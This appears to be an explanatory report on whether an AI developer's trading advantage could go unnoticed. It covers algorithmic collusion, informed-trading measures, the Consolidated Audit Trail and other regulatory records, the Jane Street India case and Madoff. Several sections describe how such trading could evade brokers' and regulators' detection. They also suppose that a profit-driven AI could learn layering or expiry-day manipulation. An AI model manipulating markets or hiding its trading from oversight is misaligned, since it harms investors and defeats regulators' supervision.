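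One study simulates a repeated version of Kyle's market with several informed algorithms, investors who ignore short-term information, and a market maker who cares about both the cost of holding shares and setting accurate prices. Each algorithm uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each order size has been in each situation. A situation consists of the asset's previous price, previous value and current value. After every trade, the algorithm adjusts one entry in the table toward the profit from that trade plus the estimated future profit from the next situation. At first it often chooses orders at random, but later it nearly always chooses the order size with the highest entry for the current situation.

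The algorithms learned to hold back in two ways. One was a kind of punishment, which they learned when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored short-term information. They traded cautiously while price movements were moderate, but after a large movement, which suggested that one of them had traded too aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while. This requires prices that reveal fairly well what the other algorithms are doing.

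In noisier markets the cause was a mistake in learning that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an algorithm tries a large purchase just as noise traders happen to be buying heavily. It pays a high price and loses money, so it gives large purchases a poor score and rarely tries them again. If noise traders happen to be selling, the purchase does very well, and the algorithm repeats it until the score falls to a realistic level. The algorithms come to undervalue large orders because they correct scores that are too high but rarely correct scores that are too low.

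Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether such traders punish each other. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. With two Q-learning traders and ordinary noise, the traders had cut back their orders 86% of the way from full competition to a perfect cartel. But the rival didn't react to the forced deviation, and the trader who deviated gained 23% of one period's competitive profit. With very little noise, the rival reacted weakly, and deviating was still profitable.

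Traders also gain little by colluding in Tran and Yu's main two-trader market, where even a perfect cartel earns only one eighth more than competing traders. But their basic market leaves out the investors who ignore short-term information, and Dou and colleagues find that punishment works only when there are many of these investors. So the test supports the explanation based on mistakes in learning, but it doesn't rule out punishment in the markets where Dou and colleagues found it.

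The language model GPT-5.5 traded at close to the competitive level, but two copies of a very small Qwen model, trained by trading against each other, earned about 15% more than competing traders would. Each copy had only learned to order exactly the number of shares that matched the value in its prompt, and it did the same when it traded alone, so the two were not acting as a cartel, though they looked like one.

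Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there is none here. He has a point about the word, but changing it would not change the extra profits.

An AI lead also weakens the case for expecting collusion, because collusion is easier when traders use similar algorithms. Dou and colleagues make this point in an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, where they describe their simulations as a proof of concept. If one trader adopts a better algorithm, it can make the others' strategies unprofitable and force them to upgrade too. When the simulated traders could choose how sophisticated to be, they often settled on less advanced methods, which avoided such a race. A laboratory that has just built a much better AI is unlikely to choose a less advanced method.

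An AI developer might profit more from other traders' shared mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that learning agents built on the same model may make the same errors, whereas the usual argument that markets are efficient despite naive traders assumes independent errors. If thousands of customers trade with agents based on one developer's model, that developer could run the model on the morning's news and guess what the agents will buy. Their orders would then be partly predictable to the developer but look like noise to everyone else.

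### Testing the standard measures on known informed trades

Researchers have several ways of estimating how much informed trading takes place in a stock. One is to estimate Kyle's λ by comparing price changes over five-minute periods with net buying. Another, the Amihud measure, divides the size of a day's price movement by the dollar volume. If a stock moves a lot on little trading, the measure is high. A third is the probability of informed trading, or PIN:

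PIN = αμ/(αμ + 2ε)

Here α is the chance that some traders have private information on a given day, μ is the number of orders they place on such a day, and ε is the daily number of uninformed orders on each side of the market. If informed traders place 50 orders on 40% of days, and uninformed traders place 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders every day, PIN is 20/220, or about 9%. Researchers can't observe these numbers directly, so they infer them from unusual imbalances between buying and selling.

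The measures are normally hard to test, because nobody knows which trades were informed. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, used regulatory filings to identify informed trades. Under the rules then in force, investors who bought more than 5% of a US company and wanted to influence its management had to file a report within ten days, listing every trade they had made in the previous 60 days. Many of these investors are activists who plan to demand changes at the company. They know their plans before anyone else does, and the share price usually rises when they announce them.

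The detailed figures come from a 2012 draft by Collin-Dufresne and Fos, which covers 1,725 reports from 2001 to 2010. The activists traded on roughly one day in two or three, and on those days they accounted for about a quarter of the volume. Prices rose by 0.62% more than the market on days when the activists traded and slightly lagged it on other days. So their buying affected prices and was large enough that one would expect the measures to register it.

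The measures fell when activists were trading, so anyone who relied on them would have concluded that informed traders were less active than usual. On days when activists traded, measured price impact was almost 30% below its average, and the Amihud measure was more than 45% lower. PIN was over 10% lower in the 60 days before a report than in the same period a year earlier.

In a summary of the research, Fos gives two explanations. Activists choose to buy when many other people are trading, so the market can absorb their orders more easily. They also use limit orders, or standing offers. The measures assume that informed traders are in a hurry and pay the bid-ask spread, but a patient trader who uses limit orders can collect the spread instead. According to a CFA Institute summary, activists become more likely to use market orders after they pass the 5% threshold, when they have only a few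 days before they must disclose the stake.

In 2012, for example, Carl Icahn's firm bought 49 million shares in the energy company Chesapeake, more than 7% of the company, in less than two months. It traded on only 18 days, and on those days the Amihud measure of illiquidity was 38% lower than on the days it didn't trade. It paid an average of $15.70 a share. In the month after it announced its stake, the price averaged $17.52, which made the shares worth about $92 million more than the firm had paid.

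An AI with a forecast for the next few months could do the same thing. An AI whose forecast expires in an hour can't wait for a busy day, and Collin-Dufresne and Fos suggest that the measures may work better for short-lived information. The activists were also mostly buying into fairly small companies, and part of what they knew was what they planned to do. An AI developer would rarely have that kind of knowledge about a company.

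The trading may be easier to detect in a related market. *Informed Trading and Option Prices* (Collin-Dufresne, Fos and Muravyev, 2015) found that on days when activists bought shares, measures of informed trading fell for the shares but rose for options on the same companies. An observer would still need a reason to look at that company on that day, since many other things move option prices.

Duarte, Hu and Young also list several other studies that question whether PIN identifies informed trading at all. With the measures that researchers commonly use, public trading data therefore seem to offer little protection against a patient trader. A superhuman AI might build better measures, but people trying to detect someone else's AI lead would by definition not have the best AI.

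### What brokers, lenders and market makers know

The market makers in Kyle's model don't know who is trading, but some real firms do. A broker knows which client sent each order. A bank that lends to the client also sees the client's positions and profits, although each of Archegos's banks saw only its own dealings with the firm. Market makers don't see names on an exchange, but many also trade with clients directly or buy blocks of orders from brokers. In those trades, they know at least what kind of client they are dealing with.

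A market maker can measure how much a client costs it by looking at prices shortly after each trade. Collin-Dufresne and Fos use a version of this calculation, the realized spread, as one of their measures. Suppose the market maker sells a share at $100.02 when the midpoint between the bid and the ask is $100.00. If the midpoint is still $100.00 five minutes later, the market maker has earned 2 cents. If it has risen to $100.05, the market maker has lost 3 cents. The result of a single trade could be chance, but an average over thousands of a client's trades shows whether that client tends to buy just before prices rise.

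The market maker can then offer clients who cost it money a wider spread or fewer shares at a time, or stop dealing with them. Small investors often get better prices than large funds because they seldom know anything the market maker doesn't.

This can greatly reduce an informed trader's profit, which in Kyle's model is proportional to the amount of noise trading around the trader's orders. If market makers could identify 90% of the noise and price it separately, σu in the example would fall from 1 million shares to 100,000. The trader's average profit in the single-round version would fall from $1 million to $100,000, even though the forecast was just as good.

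But the method works badly against slow forecasts, such as those of the AI that was right 55 times in 100 over two weeks. A market maker who checked prices after two weeks would need about 400 independent trades for the average loss to reach two standard errors. If the predicted price movement develops evenly over the two weeks, a market maker who checked after five minutes would need about 312,000 trades.

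The market maker also has little reason to wait two weeks, because it has usually resold or bought back the shares within minutes or hours. The loss falls on whoever holds the other side of the position when the two weeks are up. Those people are scattered across the market, and most never learn who bought their shares.

A large trade can also look like a skilled one. A pension fund's large purchase pushes up the price, so the market maker who sold it the first few shares loses money on them, even though the fund knew nothing about the company. A broker who ranked clients by how much market makers lost to them in the short term might therefore be more suspicious of a clumsy pension fund than of a superhuman AI that trades slowly.

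Fast traders can raise a client's costs without knowing its name. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) discusses how they might use early signs of a large order to change their standing offers before the rest of it arrives. It cites Warren Buffett's view that fast trading has made big orders more expensive, while small investors are better off than ever. Capital Fund Management did not find much reaction to its own metaorders, which suggests that a skilled trader can largely avoid being detected in this way, though a newcomer might not.

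Lenders are in the best position to notice unusual profits, because they can follow an account for months, which is long enough to distinguish a very strong strategy from luck. A lender would know from the client's name and trading record who was earning the profits, but it would have to guess whether they came from AI. It would also have a good reason to keep quiet, since a client who trades heavily and never misses a payment is very profitable.

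A developer that traded only its own cash would have no lender, but it would still need brokers. It could divide its orders among several of them, so that each saw a smaller, less remarkable client and none had a complete record of its trades. The cost is that the developer would have to set aside more capital, because a position at one broker cannot serve as collateral for an opposite position at another.

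## What exchanges and regulators record and look for

A developer can divide its orders among several brokers so that none of them sees all the orders. US regulators can still connect them, using a database that tracks orders for shares and options from the customer to the exchange and links one customer's orders at different brokers. Records of the developer's trades would reach the database within days. But predicting prices unusually well is legal, and the officials who search the database are mostly looking for forbidden conduct.

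### The Consolidated Audit Trail

For decades, American regulators who wanted to know who had traded a share sent brokers a questionnaire on blue paper. Brokers have answered electronically since the late 1980s, but people still call the system blue sheets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains the system's limits in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Blue sheets give a customer's name, address and taxpayer number, but they cover only completed trades, not orders that the customer changed or cancelled. Regulators also had separate records of orders for Nasdaq shares and for options, but merging these was slow and led to errors.

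In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, to build a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They declared it complete in July 2024. Brokers and exchanges report to CAT whenever they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order.

Suppose a fund asks one broker to buy 60,000 shares and another to buy 40,000. The first broker splits its order into 20 pieces and sends them to three exchanges. Every firm that handles a piece reports its own number for it, with enough information to match it to the previous step. The company that runs the CAT can follow the chain back from each trade to the original order. It also gives each customer a code, based on a scrambled taxpayer number, that is the same at every broker, so an official who looks up the fund's code finds both purchases.

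A developer could try to avoid this by trading through several companies with different taxpayer numbers, but the SEC's large-trader rule combines the trades of all the companies a trader controls. Anyone whose combined trades reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, has to register with the SEC and give the number it issues to all of their brokers. The fund that bought $28 million of a single stock each day would have to register after its first day. Every other large fund and trading firm has to register too, so registering would not attract attention.

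Only regulatory staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges may search the CAT, so rival traders cannot use it to find out who is outperforming them. The amount of data also makes casual browsing pointless. The CAT was originally planned for 58 billion records a day, but it received 154 trillion in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day.

The CAT has no figures for profits or positions. Officials can work out the profit of an account that buys a share in the morning and sells it in the afternoon. They can't do this reliably if the account also trades futures, swaps, currencies or foreign shares, because the CAT covers only US shares and listed options. A fund that lost $10 million on shares and made $50 million on futures would appear to have lost $10 million.

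The Options Clearing Corporation, which settles US options trades, fills part of this gap with daily reports showing the options that each large customer holds. The SEC writes that clearing reports like these are typically just a starting point for deciding whom investigators should ask for more information.

### Cuts to the database

On 13 January 2026 the SEC approved an amendment that removed customers' names and addresses from the CAT, for companies as well as people. An official who notices an interesting customer code now has to get the name from a broker, through blue sheets or a direct request. An investigator with a reason to ask could still identify a developer this way, but it is harder to start with a name, such as that of a well-known AI company, and look up what it has been trading.

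Regulators will also get some of the data later. Until recently, the CAT's operator provisionally linked each day's orders by 9 p.m. the following day and delivered a corrected version on the fifth trading day. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in March, moves the corrected version to the sixth day and ends the routine provisional one. Officials can still request provisional links for a particular date and normally get them within 14 hours, at an estimated cost of $8,000 to $12,000. Six days is fast enough to investigate past events, but much slower than a market maker, which can measure its losses to a client within minutes.

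In the same package, the exchanges asked permission to delete CAT data after three years. The original plan required them to keep it for six, and an exemption in 2025 had already reduced this to five. The exchanges estimated that the shorter period and some smaller storage cuts would save $23.5 million to $32 million a year. The SEC approved the package with modifications.

A three-year limit would make it harder to recognise a modest AI advantage from the CAT alone, because it takes about four years of returns to distinguish a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 from luck. The limit would make little difference for a large advantage, which can be recognised much sooner.

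The cuts are mainly a response to costs. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the CAT would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' original 2025 budget was over $248 million. They reduced the budget to about $156 million for 2026. Citadel Securities won a lawsuit over the funding in 2025, according to Accounting Today. The plaintiffs in a Texas class action also dispute the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

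In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should keep, change or replace the CAT, with comments due by 22 June. FINRA (2026) replied that a consolidated audit trail is essential for supervising the markets. Most of the largest trading firms would be glad to stop paying for the CAT, but without it regulators would have to go back to merging separate records by hand.

The SEC (2026) decided to keep the CAT, and on 20 November it proposed to take direct control of the system from the exchanges and pay its own costs of running it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same information. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* adds that the exchanges would keep their access to data from the whole market, and that the SEC has not decided who would operate the system or when the transfer would happen. The proposal is open for comment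 for 60 days after its official publication, so the present arrangement will continue for some time. The missing names matter more than the change of owner to a developer that wants to stay hidden.

### Reports on positions and funds

Four other kinds of report cover some of what the CAT leaves out.

| Report | Who files it | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly holdings report (Form 13F) | Large investment managers, including firms that trade their own money | US-listed shares and some options held on the last day of the quarter | Everyone, up to 45 days later |
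| Form PF | Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds | Each fund's size, borrowing, returns and main exposures | US financial regulators, in confidence |
| Futures position reports | Brokers and clearing firms | Daily positions of each large account | The US futures regulator; the public sees weekly totals without names |
| European transaction reports | Investment firms | Each trade, with the buyer, the seller and the person or algorithm that made the decision | National regulators, by the end of the next working day |

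Form PF is the only one of these that includes returns, so it is the most direct way for an American regulator to notice a fund that earns far more than others. But it applies only to advisers who manage private funds, so a developer that traded its own money would not have to file it. If the developer set up a hedge fund instead, perhaps to raise more capital, the SEC could see the results every quarter.

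The holdings reports are public, but a fund can easily keep its positions out of them. A fund that holds each position for one day reports only what it owns on four days a year, which is too little for anyone to reconstruct its trades. If it sold everything before the end of the quarter, it would have nothing to report. The reports show much more about large, slow bets on particular companies, such as those of Situational Awareness, although even these appeared after a long delay.

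Futures reports are more useful to a regulator because they arrive daily. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures, can see that one account holds a large position in oil and whether it bought before the price rose. It would need the SEC's data to see whether the same trader was also buying oil companies' shares. Since 2021, dealers have had to report share swaps to databases that regulators can search, which closes part of the reporting gap that Archegos used.

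The European reports come closest to recording that an AI is trading. An investment firm must report which person or algorithm within the firm decided on each trade, and which one carried it out. The firm identifies each algorithm by a code it chooses, so a regulator can collect all the trades that one program made and measure how well they did. But the code doesn't show whether the program is a superhuman AI or a simple rule, such as buying after the price has risen three days in a row. The regulator would have to ask the firm what the program does.

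No single official has access to all of these reports. The SEC, the futures regulator and each European authority keep their own records, and share them only in response to a request that gives a reason. An official who could see all the reports could probably detect a very profitable developer within months and identify it soon afterwards.

### What sets off an alert

Regulators and exchanges use automated searches to find trades worth investigating. Many of these searches look for patterns of manipulation, such as layering. Suppose a trader wants to sell 5,000 shares at $100.05, but the highest bid is $100.00. The trader places five orders to buy 20,000 shares each, at prices just below the bid, with no intention of buying anything. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $100.05. The trader sells to them and cancels the buy orders within seconds.

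To detect layering, exchanges and regulators look for customers who repeatedly place large orders on one side of the market, trade on the other side and then cancel the large orders. They need records of orders as well as trades, because the fake orders never become trades. The SEC notes that this is why officials use CAT data to investigate layering and similar tactics. Exchanges and regulators also look for people who trade with themselves to make a share seem active, or who trade heavily in the last minutes of the day to change the closing price.

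Searches for insider trading usually start with news. After a takeover bid, for example, investigators look at who bought the target's shares or options in the preceding weeks. Someone who has only ever owned index funds and suddenly spends $200,000 on options that expire in ten days will stand out. Investigators then look for a connection between that person and the companies, their lawyers or their bankers. FINRA sends companies lists of people who traded and asks whether anyone inside recognises a name.

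The fund in the earlier examples would hardly stand out in either kind of search. It buys 2.8% of the day's volume in the same stock every day, so a purchase the day before good news would be one of hundreds. It is wrong almost 42% of the time, far more often than someone who had read a takeover agreement would be. Like any fund that splits up its metaorders, it may cancel many orders, but it doesn't need fake ones to profit from its forecast.

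So a better forecast does not set off an alert by itself. A regulator could easily search for accounts with unusually high profits, but it would mostly find successful market makers, large funds and lucky traders, and it would have nothing to charge them with. Regulators have limited staff and good reasons to spend their time on misconduct.

An AI could still attract an investigation in two ways. It might infer from public information that a takeover is likely and make an unusually large bet on a company its fund has never traded before. To an investigator, that looks just like an insider's trade, at least until the fund explains how it reached its conclusion. The AI might also learn to manipulate prices. A program rewarded only for profit has no reason to avoid layering if it is profitable, and its owner might not notice for some time.

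Even illegal trading often escapes punishment. Undetected cases can't be counted directly, so the economists Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš estimated their number with a statistical model. The share of takeovers that lead to a prosecution is the probability of insider trading multiplied by the probability that such trading is prosecuted. If prosecutions follow 2% of takeovers, insiders might trade before 4% of them and face charges half of the time, or trade before 20% and face charges a tenth of the time. To distinguish these possibilities, a model must include factors that mainly affect one of the two probabilities. For example, a larger enforcement budget should raise the chance of prosecution for trades already made.

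Patel and Putniņš conclude that insider trading takes place before about one in five US takeovers and one in twenty quarterly earnings announcements, and that it is at least four times as common as prosecutions suggest. Their result depends on how well the model separates the probability that insider trading occurs from the probability that it is detected and prosecuted, and some factors surely affect both. But Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. They found unusually heavy options trading before about a quarter of US takeovers from 1996 to 2012, while the SEC brought cases over fewer than one in ten. Some of that trading was probably lawful speculation, and the SEC may have noticed other cases that it could not prove.

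Insider trading is easiest to investigate around takeovers, because investigators know when the news came out, which way the price moved and roughly who could have known in advance. If most insider trading around takeovers goes unpunished, a regulator is unlikely to pick out a fund that earns small sums from thousands of lawful trades a day.

### Jane Street's options trading in India

The largest recent case began in April 2024, when Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had left Jane Street to work there. It accused them of taking a secret and very valuable trading strategy. In court in New York, lawyers revealed that the strategy involved Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. The two firms settled in December 2024, but by then the Indian markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), had read about the case and started to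 examine Jane Street's trades.

India's National Stock Exchange reviewed the trading in November 2024, and SEBI's surveillance department did so in December. Neither found proof that Jane Street had moved share prices to profit from its options, and both advised against further action, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*. SEBI still asked a team from several departments to look again.

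SEBI issued an interim order against Jane Street on 3 July 2025, without hearing the firm first. The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025) reports that the order barred four Jane Street companies from the market and told them to hand over ₹4,843 crore (a crore is 10 million rupees). Fortune (2025) puts this at $570 million, out of trading gains of $4.3 billion in a little over two years.

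SEBI therefore called about 13% of the profits unlawful. The order covers January 2023 to March 2025, and the figures for each market help explain SEBI's suspicion. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) reports that Jane Street gained ₹44,358 crore on index options, which are bets on the level of a share index. It lost ₹7,208 crore on stock futures and smaller amounts on index futures and shares, which left a net profit of ₹36,671 crore. Other reports give slightly different figures, including ₹43,289 crore for the options. SEBI concluded that on some days Jane Street accepted the losses to move the index, though a firm can have good reasons to lose money in one market while earning more in another, such as paying for a hedge.

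#### The alleged trades

The allegations concern expiry days, when the level of the index fixes the final value of expiring options. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) counts 18 such days up to March 2025 on which SEBI says Jane Street distorted Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The New Indian Express counts 21 days up to May. National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days* gives 17 January 2024 as the central example.

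SEBI says on such days Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and their futures, which held up the index. While it was high, the firm built options positions that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares, the index dropped, and the options gained much more than the shares had lost.

The square-root law shows why this could be profitable. In an example with invented numbers, the shares in an index trade $5 billion a day and the index has a daily volatility of 1%. A trader buys $500 million of the shares, a tenth of the volume. With Y = 1, this raises the index by 1% × √0.1, or about 0.32%. The trader then uses options to take a position equivalent to selling $3.5 billion of the index, and afterwards sells the shares, which returns the index to its starting level. The options gain about $11 million. Buying and reselling the shares costs about a third of the price movement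 on $500 million of shares, or about $0.5 million.

The example leaves out the market impact of the options trades, which would reduce the gain. The trade works best when far more money changes hands in the options than in the shares, as on expiry days in India. Market impact is usually a cost to the trader, but this trader has no forecast and earns money from the impact itself. An AI that learned only from its profits could easily discover such a trade, especially if it traded in both markets and knew its own impact accurately.

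Jane Street denies manipulation and says the trades were ordinary index arbitrage. When options imply a higher price for the index than the shares do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and takes the opposite position in options, which brings the two prices together. An arbitrageur could therefore make both trades on the same morning, as Jane Street did. SEBI's main reply is that the options positions were several times as large as the share purchases, whereas the two sides of an arbitrage should roughly match. That is a strong point if SEBI has measured the positions correctly, but it does not establish why the firm traded as it did.

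National Herald reports a further allegation that Jane Street used an Indian company to get around limits on foreign investors. Splitting trades among several companies also makes the overall pattern harder to see, because one company's share purchases may have no obvious connection to another's options.

#### The appeal

The trading ban was short. Jane Street deposited the money by 14 July 2025, and SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) explains that most of the restrictions ended with the deposit, although the firm must still refrain from manipulation. Jane Street could then have returned to the Indian market, but by September it had chosen not to, according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025).

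That month Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears challenges to SEBI's decisions. The appeal has so far been about documents. Jane Street wants the reports of the two reviews that found no manipulation, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and records of the other side of its trades. SEBI says it has provided everything it relied on. It considers the other traders' identities irrelevant because it doesn't accuse any of them of helping Jane Street.

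When the hearings continued in October 2026, Jane Street again denied manipulation, as Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports. A day later SEBI complained that the firm was asking for an "absurd" amount of data to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that on 21 October the tribunal postponed its decision, which will settle only which documents Jane Street gets. SEBI is still investigating and has said that its final order could be much wider, so both the amount and the finding of manipulation may change.

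#### What exposed the profits

Jane Street had traded in India for at least 15 months of the period covered by SEBI's order before the lawsuit made its profits public. The exchange had records of every trade and could have added them up at any time, but the investigation seems to have started with news reports from a New York courtroom. When officials studied the trades, two reviews found nothing to pursue. Surveillance data were still essential for building the case.

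A competitor's complaint may have kept SEBI's investigation going. Jane Street's lawyer told the tribunal that a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates complained to SEBI and met one of its board members in person, and that this led SEBI to set up the new team. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports the claim, which SEBI has not confirmed. The claim helps Jane Street argue that SEBI had no good reason to reopen the matter, but it is plausible, because another fund trading the same options would have the skill to recognise the pattern and a reason to complain.

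The earlier reviews may also have found nothing for a more innocent reason. By Jane Street's account, they covered only 16 and 17 of the 27 months in the final order. The later team may have found better evidence in the remaining months, or it may have judged the same evidence differently.

The Indian profits would eventually have come out anyway. Jane Street's Indian company reported trading gains of ₹4,700 crore for the year to March 2025, nearly six times the previous year's. Bloomberg wrote about the figures in January 2026, about ten months after the year ended. A developer that traded through a local company could face the same kind of disclosure.

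Any developer with a secret trading method would face the problem that led to Jane Street's lawsuit. When employees who know the method leave for a competitor, the firm can sue and risk revealing it in court, or stay silent and let the competitor use it. Renaissance also took that risk when it sued, but its thousands of small signals were hard to reveal in court. Jane Street's strategy was much easier to reveal, since a rival could learn a lot from just the name of the country and the amount the strategy had earned.

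## Telling an AI advantage from luck, fraud and inside information

A trader whose returns look extraordinarily good to a lender or an investigator may have better AI than anyone else. Luck, hidden risk, false accounts, inside information, manipulation, fast connections and ordinary human skill can also produce returns that look just as good, at least for a while.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

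If a fund's return averages μ a year above the risk-free rate, with a yearly standard deviation of σ, then the average of T years of returns has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing the average return by its standard error gives a test statistic:

t = μ / (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

A fund without skill has an expected t-statistic of zero, and its t-statistic will exceed 3 in about one case in 740. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 2 has an expected t-statistic of 3 after (3/2)² = 2.25 years.

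An observer who picks out a fund because it did well needs a higher threshold. Among 10,000 funds without skill, 13 or 14 will have a t-statistic above 3 by luck, and those are the funds people will notice. Keeping the chance of even one such false alarm at 5% means setting each fund's chance of passing by luck at five in a million, which requires a t-statistic of about 4.4.

| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach 3 | Time to reach 4.4 |
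|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 years | 78 years |
| 1 | 9 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 2.25 years | 4.9 years |
| 4 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 6.5 months |

These times are longer than the ones given earlier for a developer testing its own model, because a developer with only one model to test can reasonably accept a t-statistic of 2.

These times are still optimistic, because half of all funds will do worse than expected and won't have reached the bar of 4.4 by then. For a 90% chance of reaching it, a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 2 needs about eight years, and one with a ratio of 6 needs 11 months. Judging a fund this quickly also takes daily results, which lenders have but a hedge fund's clients often don't, because six months of monthly returns are only six numbers.

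An AI that makes many separate bets would pass the test much sooner. The AI that traded one stock daily had a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 after market impact. If it traded a hundred such stocks and the results were independent, its ratio would be 13, and it would reach the test's threshold of 4.4 in about 29 trading days. Real results are partly correlated, so it would take longer, but someone with the complete record could probably rule out luck within a year. The AI that made ten bets a year on one stock had a ratio of 0.26 and would need almost 300 years to pass.

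### How Markopolos judged Madoff's returns

Bernard Madoff's fund easily passed the luck test, although its profits did not exist. Madoff paid earlier investors with money from later ones, in a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in December 2008. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) analysed the results of Fairfield Sentry, a fund that placed its clients' money with him. Over almost 18 years, it reported an average return of 10.59% a year with a volatility of only 2.45%. Its Sharpe ratio of 2.47 gives a t-statistic of about 10.5.

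Madoff said he used a strategy called split-strike conversion. He claimed to buy shares in large US companies, along with put options that would limit his losses if the market fell sharply. To pay for the puts, he supposedly sold call options, which meant giving up gains if the market rose sharply. Between those two limits, the fund should have risen and fallen with the market.

Harry Markopolos, who worked at an investment firm with a similar product, saw that Bernard Madoff's stated strategy could not explain his reported returns. Markopolos's notes, which the SEC released as *Requested Files* (2001), list three possibilities: Madoff was extremely talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from something other than the stated strategy, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme. Madoff had reported 3 losing months out of 87, while the market had 26. His reported returns had a correlation of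 0.06 with the market. In August 1998, when the S&P 500 fell 14.58%, he reported a gain of 0.30%.

Markopolos then checked whether the market was large enough for the strategy. He estimated that Madoff was investing $3 billion to $7 billion this way, or possibly more, and the strategy required call options covering the same amount. On 2 May 2000, all the outstanding call options of the relevant kind on the Chicago exchange covered $7.9 billion of shares. Madoff would have needed between 38% and 89% of them, and other options traders would have noticed such a large customer.

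None of this distinguished a Ponzi scheme from real profits made in some other way. Madoff also owned a brokerage, and some investors believed he profited from seeing its customers' orders. Markopolos estimated that knowing the orders was worth 3 cents a share over one minute and 12 cents over 15 minutes. He doubted this knowledge could explain such steady returns but did not rule it out. He also wrote that he had no hard evidence of fraud.

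Bernard and Boyle later used historical prices to simulate the strategy Madoff claimed to follow. It returned 11.68% a year, more than Madoff reported, but with a volatility of 10.72% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.657. More realistic option prices lowered the return by about five percentage points. Madoff's reported returns were therefore plausible in size but absurdly steady.

The SEC received versions of Markopolos's complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation*, the agency dismissed the first two and opened an investigation only after the third, which listed about 30 warning signs. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports that Markopolos told Congress he thought only one of the SEC's 3,500 staff understood the strategy.

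His method works less well on a secretive trader. He could compare Madoff's returns with the strategy Madoff described, but an AI developer trading its own money needn't describe its strategy to anyone. Checking whether the market is large enough to produce the claimed profits still works, because a trader who claims to earn more than the market allows must be wrong or lying.

### The SEC's search for suspicious returns

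After failing to catch Madoff's fraud, the SEC began to search for funds whose returns looked too good, in a programme called the Aberrational Performance Inquiry. In March 2011 its enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, told a congressman that the agency would look for anybody "beating the market indexes by 3 percent and doing it on a steady basis", according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission’s Operations* (2011).

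The steadiness of a fund's lead over its index matters more than the 3%. If the lead averages 3% a year with a standard deviation of 6%, the fund needs 36 years to reach a t-statistic of 3. With a standard deviation of 1%, it needs only one year. The SEC later said it had no fixed threshold. Financier Worldwide's *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct* (2013) explains that the SEC's computers looked for unusually high returns and for returns that stayed steady while markets were unstable. Staff then checked whether each unusual result had an innocent explanation.

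The cases that followed were about dishonest managers. The SEC (2011) accused one portfolio manager of giving brokers false prices for two hard-to-sell investments, overstating their value by as much as $163 million. Another manager put his investors' money into a struggling company that he chaired. The SEC alleged that a third, Chetan Kapur of ThinkStrategy, reported a gain of 4.6% for 2008 when his fund had lost 90%. That figure comes from BATR Daily Business Report's *SEC Ups Its Game to Identify Rogue Firms* (2011), a repost of a press report. It adds that an SEC official kept a chart of about 100 suspicious hedge funds in his office, and that a colleague described some of them as "just very good".

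Statistical screening finds dishonest funds more often than chance would. In research summarized by the CFA Institute, hedge funds that had faced regulatory charges or investor lawsuits were more likely to have reported suspicious return patterns. But screening can lead to weak cases. In 2012 the SEC sued Yorkville Advisors, a hedge fund firm, in the seventh case from the Inquiry. More than five years later a judge found "no material evidence of fraud or negligence" behind the main claims, according to Reuters' *Judge Axes Key SEC Claims*. The two sides then agreed to drop the rest (SEC, *Parties Stipulate to Dismiss Remaining Claims*, 2018).

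The Inquiry may have ended by January 2016, when the SEC (2016) wrote in a press release that it "focused on" suspicious hedge fund returns but described another programme in the present tense. The closest thing to a successor may be the Center for Risk and Quantitative Analysis, which the SEC set up in 2013. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the Center built a database of past illegal trades to search for similar patterns, and had helped with more than 100 cases by 2016.

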